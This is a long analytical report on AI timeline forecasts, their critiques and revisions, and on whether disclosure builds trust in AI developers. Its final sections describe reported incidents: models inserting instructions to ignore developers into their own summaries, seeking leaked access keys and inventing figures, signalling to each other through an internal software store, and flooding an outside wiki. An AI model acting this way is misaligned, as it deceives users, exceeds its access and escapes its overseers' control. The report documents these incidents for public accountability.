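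Tom Davidson added that effect in his Full Takeoff Model. He kept the brain as the starting point, divided research into many tasks, and estimated how much additional effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of them to all of them. Epoch AI's GATE uses a similar method and also models how automation affects the wider economy, which then pays for more AI. The AI Futures Model leaves out these economic effects.

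Davidson's model, with its original settings, put AGI in 2040. Newer data on computing power and algorithms moves the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This shows readers that the world changed faster than he expected, without their having to decide whether his equations were wrong. GATE, another model, gives 2034 with its median settings.

A set of published ranges can also let readers check a conclusion directly. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimated how much software improves when research effort doubles. They call the number of resulting software doublings r, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6 and treated equal ratios within that range as equally likely. The chance of acceleration is then

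log(3.6 ÷ 1) ÷ log(3.6 ÷ 0.4) = 58%

This matches their published figure of about 60%. Someone who thinks r could be as low as 0.2 can extend the range and get 44%. Readers can easily check the calculation, but it isn't evidence for the range.

Kwa's simplified model exposes less detail than the AI Futures Model but is much easier to follow. He drops time horizon and research taste and starts from the fraction of AI research that AI can already do, f. If AI does its share almost instantly and people do the rest, research workers speed up by

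1 ÷ (1 − f)

An f of 0.5 doubles their speed, and an f of 0.99 multiplies it by 100. Kwa put f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026. He deliberately chose several cautious assumptions, including no superexponential growth, and his median estimate for when AI would do 99% of the work was 2032.

One of the most important inputs is how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing 50% of the work to doing 73%. Kwa's range is from about 4.5 to 67 times as much. He describes his numbers as educated guesses and says the project took about 15 hours. METR published the code and a chart of how much each input changes the predicted date. Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Project's results still hold when the model is simplified considerably. This supports the structure of the original model, but the two models share ideas and some estimates, so they could also share errors.

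Surveys give readers much less information about how forecasts were made. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all human jobs. The answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of an event by a given year or for the year at a given probability. Because the results didn't include the respondents' calculations, nobody could trace where the difference came from.

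Some surveys, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, also ask experts to explain their forecasts. These explanations can include considerations that no model does, such as a war or a change in the law. But if an expert writes that a shortage of data will slow AI down, readers still don't know whether that added one year to the forecast or ten. With the AI Futures Model, readers can change an input and see how much the forecast changes, but only if the forecasters included that input.

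## Objections to published forecasting models, and how the forecasts have fared

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal reviewed the roughly 300 lines of code behind the timelines forecast in *AI 2027* and called the work "pretty bad". The forecast estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, which titotal describes as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Many of the complaints were specific to that model, but one applies to any model with many adjustable inputs. Forecasters can choose inputs that produce the date they already believe, and so present a hunch as the result of a calculation.

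### Choosing the curve

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, extended METR's 80% time horizons from 15 minutes in early 2025. They gave roughly 40% probability to steady doubling. They gave about as much to superexponential growth, in which the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the last. On that second curve, the time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

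which never exceeds 45 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks was enough. Jurkovic's requirement is about 80 times smaller, but the curve reaches it only eight months sooner, after 29 months instead of 37. A Reddit user went further and started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

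Titotal accepted that an equation can fail outside its range and still be useful within it, but wanted a reason to choose this curve over the many others that grow faster than exponentially. The forecasters had not explained the figure of 10%, and they kept it fixed in every simulation although it had one of the largest effects on the forecast date. They cited a recent speed-up in METR's data, but a faster steady trend or a one-off jump would fit the speed-up just as well.

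One of their arguments for superexponential growth was evidence against it. They noted that companies had begun to release models sooner after training, about one month for Grok 3 against a rumoured seven for GPT-4. Suppose developers release two models 24 months apart, after holding the first for seven months and the second for one. They finished training the models 30 months apart. If the time horizon doubled six times in between, each doubling took five months, not the four that the release dates suggest.

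The forecasters had also shared a graph on social media showing a curve that their model rarely produced.

#### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes, apologised for the graph and dropped the argument about release delays. They also agreed that their forecast for RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, was inconsistent with their forecast for time horizons. At first they doubted that the critique would move their median much, but Lifland later said that it might. His median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, partly because of corrections to the model, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

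Lifland and Kokotajlo did not concede that forecasters should leave out whatever they cannot measure. Lifland had put the chance of superexponential growth at 45%, and he thought titotal's alternative curve was less plausible than his own. He also defended using judgement to adjust a trend when the forecaster knows something the data do not include. The two called their model the "least bad" one available and challenged critics to build a better one.

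One commenter replied that nobody should grade a forecast on a curve. The commenter added that a forecaster who chooses the function and settings by feel might as well draw the graph by hand.

But titotal could not have found the 45-month ceiling in a hand-drawn graph. This is a good reason to publish a weak model, provided its authors say clearly how much of it is judgement. Lifland admitted that *AI 2027* had not said so prominently. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because some readers might then dismiss the forecast altogether, and conceded that this could be motivated reasoning. This is the weakest part of his defence, because the site had almost a million visitors within weeks and very few of them can have read the code.

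### Distributions reported as dates

After the group released its new model in December 2025, the press reported that its forecasts had moved later. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In Croatia, tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'* relayed a story from The Independent that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the 2030s, and the forecast for superintelligence to about 2034. The Japanese editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gave the new dates as May 2031 for AGI and July 2034 for superintelligence, a delay of about four years, but warned that these were representative values from a probability model.

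The AI Futures Project published a correction saying it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Most of the scenario's writers chose that year because they thought it was about the most likely single year (the mode). The median is usually later because the forecast includes some chance of a long delay. Several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median, or with the model's result when every input is set to its median, which differs from both. Some had also attributed the website's default dates to Kokotajlo, although the settings were Lifland's.

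Comparing medians for AGI gives a smaller change. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, a shift of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Lifland's moved about three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035.

The dates in a scenario may be earlier than the dates its writers consider most likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the writers depicted what they thought most likely on the big questions, then filled in details that were each unlikely. If writers repeatedly ask what will most likely happen next, their dates come out too early. Suppose AI must pass through four stages, each most likely to take three months but averaging six because of a long tail. A writer who gives every stage its most likely length gets a total of 12 months. If each stage follows a gamma distribution, a common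 choice for waiting times, the most likely total is 21 months.

The group accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. Yet in November 2026 it gave its next forecast the headline "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". A journalist could copy a date from that headline, even though the group gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at nearly everything before 2028.

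Misreporting is a good reason for forecasters to lead with a range and give the same statistic every time, but not to keep their numbers private. The group could correct the newspapers only because it had published its earlier medians.

### Hype and racing

Tportal reports that Gary Marcus, a retired professor of neuroscience and a frequent critic of AI companies, called the scenario science-fiction nonsense. A broader complaint is that talk of AI surpassing people helps the companies sell it. The writer Cory Doctorow, interviewed in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), urges people in his new book to stop repeating such claims. According to the interviewer, Doctorow thinks they are untrue and distract from what is mostly a dispute about labour, including bosses who replace workers with chatbots.

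The record since early 2025 can be used to check whether forecasts exaggerate. It is harder to test whether they make companies or governments race. Developers paid attention to *AI 2027*, and its authors spoke at OpenAI within weeks of publication, but this doesn't show that anyone sped up. Company leaders also see their own internal models, and OpenAI had set its own target of an automated researcher by March 2028, so they probably learn little from an outsider's predicted date. Investors and officials know less, so a forecast could influence them more.

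In January 2026 the group moved its forecasts to later dates. If early dates feed a race, this change should have slowed it slightly, but the effect would be hard to detect in spending plans because revenue influences them much more. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $100 billion a year by July, which gives investors a stronger reason to spend than any forecast does.

The November forecast shows why the objection is still worth taking seriously. The group uses its early date to argue for an industry-wide pause, and in the same passage warns that China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman researcher and maybe its weights. A reader who already wants to beat China could take that warning as a reason to hurry and to spend more on security. Each time it publishes an early date, the group would have to explain why a pause is safer, and it cannot control whether people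 repeat the call for a pause or the warning about China.

### Benchmarks and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasters are extending the wrong trend. OpenAI and Google have both published how often their AI agents succeed on tasks of different lengths in the companies' own work. The agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmark scores put these lengths at roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long). The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

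METR has long known that its tasks are tidier than real ones, and that an expert who knows a project works up to ten times as fast as the skilled newcomers METR timed. Naam credits the *AI 2027* forecasters with allowing for such a gap, but he finds it much larger than tenfold and thinks it is growing.

The growth of the gap matters more for a forecast than its size. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real tasks and on benchmarks both doubled every 4.3 months, real work would trail the benchmarks by less than two years, and a forecaster could allow for it by requiring a longer horizon. Naam's evidence that the gap is widening comes from OpenAI, where the 80% horizon on internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, no fixed allowance will be enough. However, the evidence covers only four months at one company.

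Ryan Greenblatt gave a very different estimate in April. He put the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen internal ones at a factor of two or three and saw no sign that it was growing rapidly, Redwood Research reported. He also found a gap in the other direction, with a 50% horizon on large, easy-to-check software tasks around 20 times the one on METR's tasks.

Part of the disagreement may come from the 80% threshold, which is very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with length. Take the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27. Suppose that 15% of real tasks fail however short they are, because the instructions are unclear or a tool breaks. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model must then succeed on

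0.80 ÷ 0.85 = 94%

of the rest. On the logistic curve through those two points, it does so only for tasks of about two and a half minutes. The 80% horizon has fallen more than tenfold, although the model is just as capable as before.

Naam tried to account for this problem by raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He says other reasonable allowances would not change his conclusions much. But the ratio depends so heavily on a correction for bad instructions that it is an unreliable measure of how far AI is from replacing researchers. His comparison with *AI 2027* has another weakness if he used the graph that its authors had apologised for, because that curve was ahead of their model's forecast.

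A weaker version of his main point still holds. An AI that fails one in five 16-minute tasks still needs people working with it, whatever the reason for the failures, because a researcher's real work is full of unclear instructions. He could make this argument only because OpenAI and Google had released the data. He used almost nothing from Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind.

### How AI 2027 has fared

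The AI 2027 scenario contained enough numbers for its authors to check it against events. For each number, they calculated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario, where 100% means on pace and 50% means half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall figure at about 65% in February. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised it to about 75% in July as more data came in, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90%.

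The average hides large differences:

| Measure | In the scenario or its model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, against the graph the authors shared | 1 | 0.66 |
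| 80% time horizon, against a typical run of the model | 1 | 1.04 |

The last two rows use the same measurements. Progress on time horizons was a third slower than forecast or almost exactly on pace, depending on whether those measurements are compared with the graph or with the model, so titotal's complaint about the graph was substantive.

The authors also had to choose how to average the predictions. Grouping them into categories gave between 58 and 66%, while averaging them individually gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures, which is to their credit because they were grading their own predictions. They also thought most of the scenario's descriptions, such as coding agents that behave more like employees, were on pace, but descriptions are easier to grade generously.

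A slower pace moves the dates in a simple way. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the pace these become

21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months

or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the same events would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. The authors thought even the first answer too early, because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, and moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

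How much AI speeds up research is the most important quantity in the scenario, and in February it was also among the furthest behind the forecast. The forecasters' own scoring put the speedup at only 17% of the predicted level, which they explained mainly by saying they had lowered their estimate of what it was when the scenario began. A scenario can therefore score 65% on benchmarks, data centres and revenue and still be badly wrong about the quantity its ending depends on.

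### How other forecasters did

*AI 2027* was still one of the more accurate forecasts, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. What they expected within six months usually arrived in six to 18 months.

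| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
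| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, which test mathematics and programming, were more optimistic than most but still far too low. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027. He attributes his errors partly to assuming that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow about halfway back to its earlier rate.

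The hype objection looks weak against these results, at least as a claim that forecasters exaggerate what AI can do in a year or two. Naam's criticism applies to the benchmarks in the table but not to the revenue. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. However, Todd chose the questions and scored his own forecasts along with other people's. None of the questions tests whether AI will automate its own development, so a forecaster could get every row right and still be wrong by decades about when that will happen. Todd also correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

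How accurate the forecasts look also depends on when they are scored. Some forecasters overestimated AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses how much they should change their minds as a result. Respondents to one survey expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, but the actual top score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by half. The forecasts would have looked mixed in December 2025, but Todd scored them ten months later, after a year of very fast progress.

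### The November 2026 revision

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The largest single reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November.

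#### From "twice as fast" to 1.7

METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. The forecasters needed one number for how much AI multiplied the pace, and arrived at 1.7. Several calculations lead there. If one starts from the measured 1.9 and gives AI 80% of the increase over the old pace, the result is

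1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

If the causes multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them, AI's share belongs in the exponent:

2^0.8 = 1.74

Dividing Anthropic's doubled pace by what it would be without the AI-driven part gives 1.67.

The choice of formula matters much less than the uncertainty in the inputs. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Over that range, the second formula gives results from 1.2 to 2.4, even with AI's share held at 80%, which is itself a guess.

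A pace of 1.7 also requires much more than researchers who are 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the difference. Better models come from better methods and from more training compute. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress, and AI speeds up only the methods. To raise the total pace to 1.7, methods must improve 2.4 times as fast, since

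(1 + 2.4) ÷ 2 = 1.7

Finding methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, researchers must do 2.4² times as much work, or nearly six times. Cotra calculated that a full doubling of the pace would take four to nine times as much. She then raised her estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as a company uses up the easy ones. That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported and far above Kwa's estimate of about 2.5. Her estimate is higher than Kwa's mainly because Kwa did not separate progress in methods from progress due to training compute.

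#### How the date moved

The forecasters tried several methods, most of them much simpler than their own model:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
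| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI multiplies the pace by 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method is the easiest to misread, because its February 2027 date comes from a small and unusual group of runs. In August, the most aggressive version of the model, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because the remaining runs grew less steeply.

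A forecaster who trusted the August model should also have asked whether METR's estimate was too high. Suppose the chance of a true speed-up of 1.7 or more was 4%, and that METR would report a result like this 60% of the time if the speed-up was that large and 10% of the time if it was not. After the report, the chance is

(0.04 × 0.6) ÷ (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

If METR would make such a mistake only 1% of the time, the chance rises to 71%. Keeping only the runs that match 1.7 skips this step, so it makes sense only for someone who is almost certain of METR's number or no longer believes the old model. The forecasters had partly stopped believing the old model. They looked for what had gone wrong with it but reached no firm answer, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

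#### Who was not persuaded

Karthik Tadepalli largely accepted METR's findings in an earlier explainer but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company has a strong reason to give its researchers more of this compute when they become more productive. He calculates that if Anthropic had doubled the growth of its experiment compute, its overall pace would have risen by a factor of 1.24 without any help from AI, leaving a factor of only about 1.5 (1.9 ÷ 1.24) for everything else. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, also find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

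Tadepalli then argues that if AI made each researcher's work go seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies work goes only about 1.3 times as fast. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the answer measures the gain from a year of newer models, not the whole contribution of AI, and it comes from OpenAI rather than Anthropic. The result makes seven times as fast hard to believe, but it doesn't show that the true figure is 1.3.

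He also objects to the later part of the forecast, where the group put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Such AI would outdo top human experts at virtually every task, including those outside AI research, but METR's evidence covers only how fast Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks. Someone who already thought AI would struggle to gather data on medicine or management, however quickly it improved its own code, has learned nothing new about that from METR.

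Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the change was in the right direction but too large, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also wondered why people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace for months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's report "is missing too much". The magazine adds that the most alarmed people are a small circle who know each other well. When several of them change their forecast dates in the same week after reading the same redacted document, those changes are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

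### Revising in both directions

The November change was the latest of many. The AI Futures Project has published its two main forecasters' medians for AGI going back years:

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

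Other forecasters also revised their estimates. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt substantially lowered his probability of AGI before 2029, after AI systems had not reached eight-hour time horizons by that summer. By April 2026, he had revised his forecast in the opposite direction. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts of 14 January 2026 felt much too conservative by February.

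Changing direction is not in itself a sign of bad forecasting. If forecasters could tell that next month's evidence would bring the date forward, they should bring it forward today. So a good forecaster's changes should be hard to predict, and a long series in one direction suggests someone who learns too slowly. By this test, Lifland's worst period was from 2021 to April 2025, when his median moved earlier at every step, by 29 years in all. The later reversals look healthier. (Medians also drift later simply because time passes and AGI does not arrive, which accounts for some of Kokotajlo's change in 2025.)

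The size of the changes is more worrying. A government cannot tell which year to prepare for from a forecast whose median moves by years after one report from one company. Readers could see this uncertainty in the wide ranges. In August, Lifland's 10% and 90% dates for an Automated Coder were June 2027 and October 2070, so an arrival in 2027 would not contradict that forecast. But almost any outcome would be consistent with a range that wide. The figure of under 4% was much more specific, and if METR is right, the model failed on it.

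The group has revised its forecasts honestly, but its dates are unreliable. It published the 4% figure itself, along with the model's earlier settings, and nobody could have found the failure otherwise. Readers may find it most useful to see how heavily the November forecast depends on METR's two numbers. Anyone who thinks that AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80% can put the speed-up at about 1.4, and has much less reason to move the date to 2027.

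We will soon be able to settle part of the argument, but the forecast holds only if there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown". Both OpenAI and Anthropic had already delayed some training by weeks that autumn. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, people will disagree about whether such pauses were substantial. The forecasters could prevent that by saying now how many months of delay would count.

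## Whether disclosure earns trust

When the AI Futures Project published the 4% figure, it gave readers a reason to doubt its dates but also a reason to believe its account of them. Developers face the same trade-off whenever they reveal something unflattering. Supporters of openness often expect the public to reward it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists public trust among the things that greater transparency can advance. Researchers have studied whether people trust open companies more, but have done much less work on whether openness helps people trust only the companies that deserve it.

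### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that the goal should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. People place trust well when they trust those who are trustworthy, meaning honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand, and don't trust those who aren't. To do this they need evidence they can assess, and O'Neill doubted that transparency always supplies it. Publishing everything can give readers more material than they can sort through, and people who know that their words will become public may write more evasively.

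Disclosure can therefore raise trust without shifting it towards the developers who deserve it. Suppose the public trusts three of five careful developers and three of five careless ones. All ten then publish polished safety reports that contain no real evidence, and the public now trusts four of each. Trust has risen by a third, but half of it still goes to careless developers. If the reports had contained real evidence, the public might have trusted four careful developers and one careless one. Trust would then have been 80% well placed, but the number of trusted developers would have fallen from six to five, so disclosure would have looked like a failure in an opinion poll.

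### What experiments have found

There is little evidence about AI companies in particular. The most relevant experiment is in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025). In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore each graded 40 imaginary companies that differed in five ways, including how fully they explained their AI. The researchers analysed each person's last 27 grades, 16,200 in all.

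A company with the worst description on all five counts got a grade of about 2.9. Full explanations added 1.8 points, more than anything else, and selective explanations added 0.9. Being able to handle many complex situations added only 0.14.

However, the participants never saw an explanation. They read one line saying that the company provided explanations, and they had no way to detect a lie, so the experiment measured the benefit of appearing open. A company that chose what to explain still got about half the benefit of one that explained everything, which suggests that a developer could benefit from publishing only good news.

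Researchers have studied openness in governments for longer than in AI developers. Ripamonti (2024), in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, reviewed 46 studies and found that surveys often link openness to trust, while experiments give more ambiguous results. Many of the surveys ask the same person whether the government is open and whether it deserves trust, and someone with a generally positive outlook may say yes to both. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) pools 49 studies and reports a small positive average effect of 0.13. *Transparency and trust* reports three experiments in which openness did not increase trust in a government organisation, and could reduce it among people who were disappointed by how open the organisation was. An AI developer that promises openness and then publishes a heavily cut report may lose trust in the same way.

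#### Admitting bad news

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when someone confesses before anyone else can expose them. *Softening the blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) found in three experiments that people trusted a company more if it revealed its own bad news than if a third party did, but only when the company already had a poor reputation. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reported six experiments with fictional wrongdoers, such as a politician who had taken a forbidden donation. He seemed more trustworthy, though no more expert, if he also explained why he was confessing or how he had found the problem. The explanation helped even when he did nothing to make amends. But *Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016) found that the benefit of stealing thunder disappeared once people knew the message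 was meant to persuade them.

*The transparency dilemma* (Reimann and Schilke) reports 13 experiments on people and firms that admit to using AI in their work. Admitting it lowered trust, and exposure by someone else lowered it more. But a company that stays silent may never be exposed, so its decision also depends on the chance of being found out. In one example from the University of Arizona, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI. If exposure would have lowered it by 24%, a professor who cared only about reputation should admit to using AI when the chance of exposure is above two thirds (16 ÷ 24). By this reasoning, outsiders who can discover incidents for themselves encourage voluntary disclosure more than appeals to honesty do.

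One small study comes closer to O'Neill's question. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with different labels about the use of AI. Only the detailed label reduced trust, but both it and a one-line label led people to check sources more often. Readers who check sources can better judge what to trust, even if they trust less. None of these experiments tests whether disclosure helps people tell a careful AI company from a careless one.

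### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 for what they publish about their main models. It covers the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it after release. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports that the average score has dropped almost to its starting level.

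| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) |

Changes in method explain part of this movement in scores. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports, which revealed much that had not been public. In 2025 they changed the indicators for the first time, as Stanford HAI points out, and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. The newcomers cannot explain all of the fall, because six companies from the 2024 edition also lost points: Amazon 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Harder questions may account for some of those losses, but some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

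Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta are all in a middle group that averages 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers gain little from ranking high but want to avoid ranking very low.

A score shows how much a company publishes, and a careless company could publish a lot. The score also reflects how much effort the company puts into answering, since companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. The researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. Readers need to know how much a developer's training data overlaps with the tests to judge its test results, and no company disclosed that adequately. The index is a good record of which facts are missing, but IBM's score of 95 does not mean its models are safer than Anthropic's.

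### Six incidents OpenAI chose to report

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily published reports on six incidents, along with rules for reporting more. An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote itself instructions, including some to ignore developers' messages, in the summaries it used to continue long tasks. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. When a user asked another model for earnings figures, it searched GitHub for leaked access keys, failed to get the figures and made them up. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that models in training environments OpenAI meant to keep separate used an internal software store as a message board.

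These are embarrassing admissions, and no industry standard called for them. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI conceding that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

The timing makes these disclosures less impressive. Less than two weeks earlier, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised a reporting framework. Reuters found that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki and decided against telling the public. The company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI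 “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI had admitted some other incidents only after third parties reported them.

OpenAI's reputation was therefore already damaged when it confessed, and Fennis and Stroebe found that confession helps in that situation. Readers who saw the reports as damage control may have reacted more like Lee's participants.

The new rules are better evidence of trustworthiness than the six reports, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI follows them. Any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Staff who think the company has wrongly decided against publishing can appeal to senior leaders. But OpenAI decides how to classify each case, and complex cases, which usually involve third parties, take longer and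 have no comparable deadline. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably be classified as complex. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, had already told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has limits.

OpenAI says the six reports are not a full account and do not show how often models misbehave. Outsiders could estimate how complete its reporting is by checking whether OpenAI had already reported the incidents they discover independently. If it had reported four out of ten, it is probably disclosing around 40% of the incidents outsiders can find. Only an assessor with access to internal records could make the same comparison for incidents that leave no trace outside the company.

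### Three dismissals

Disclosure also depends on employees who deal with outsiders. In October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three of them, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni, the two critics of OpenAI's terms for assessors, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang had campaigned for slower AI development.

The two sides give these accounts:

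- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
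- Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
- Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to that inbox for work, and says she could not get the IT department to remove it.
- OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once, and that the violations went beyond contact with an outside evaluator. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denies that it has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

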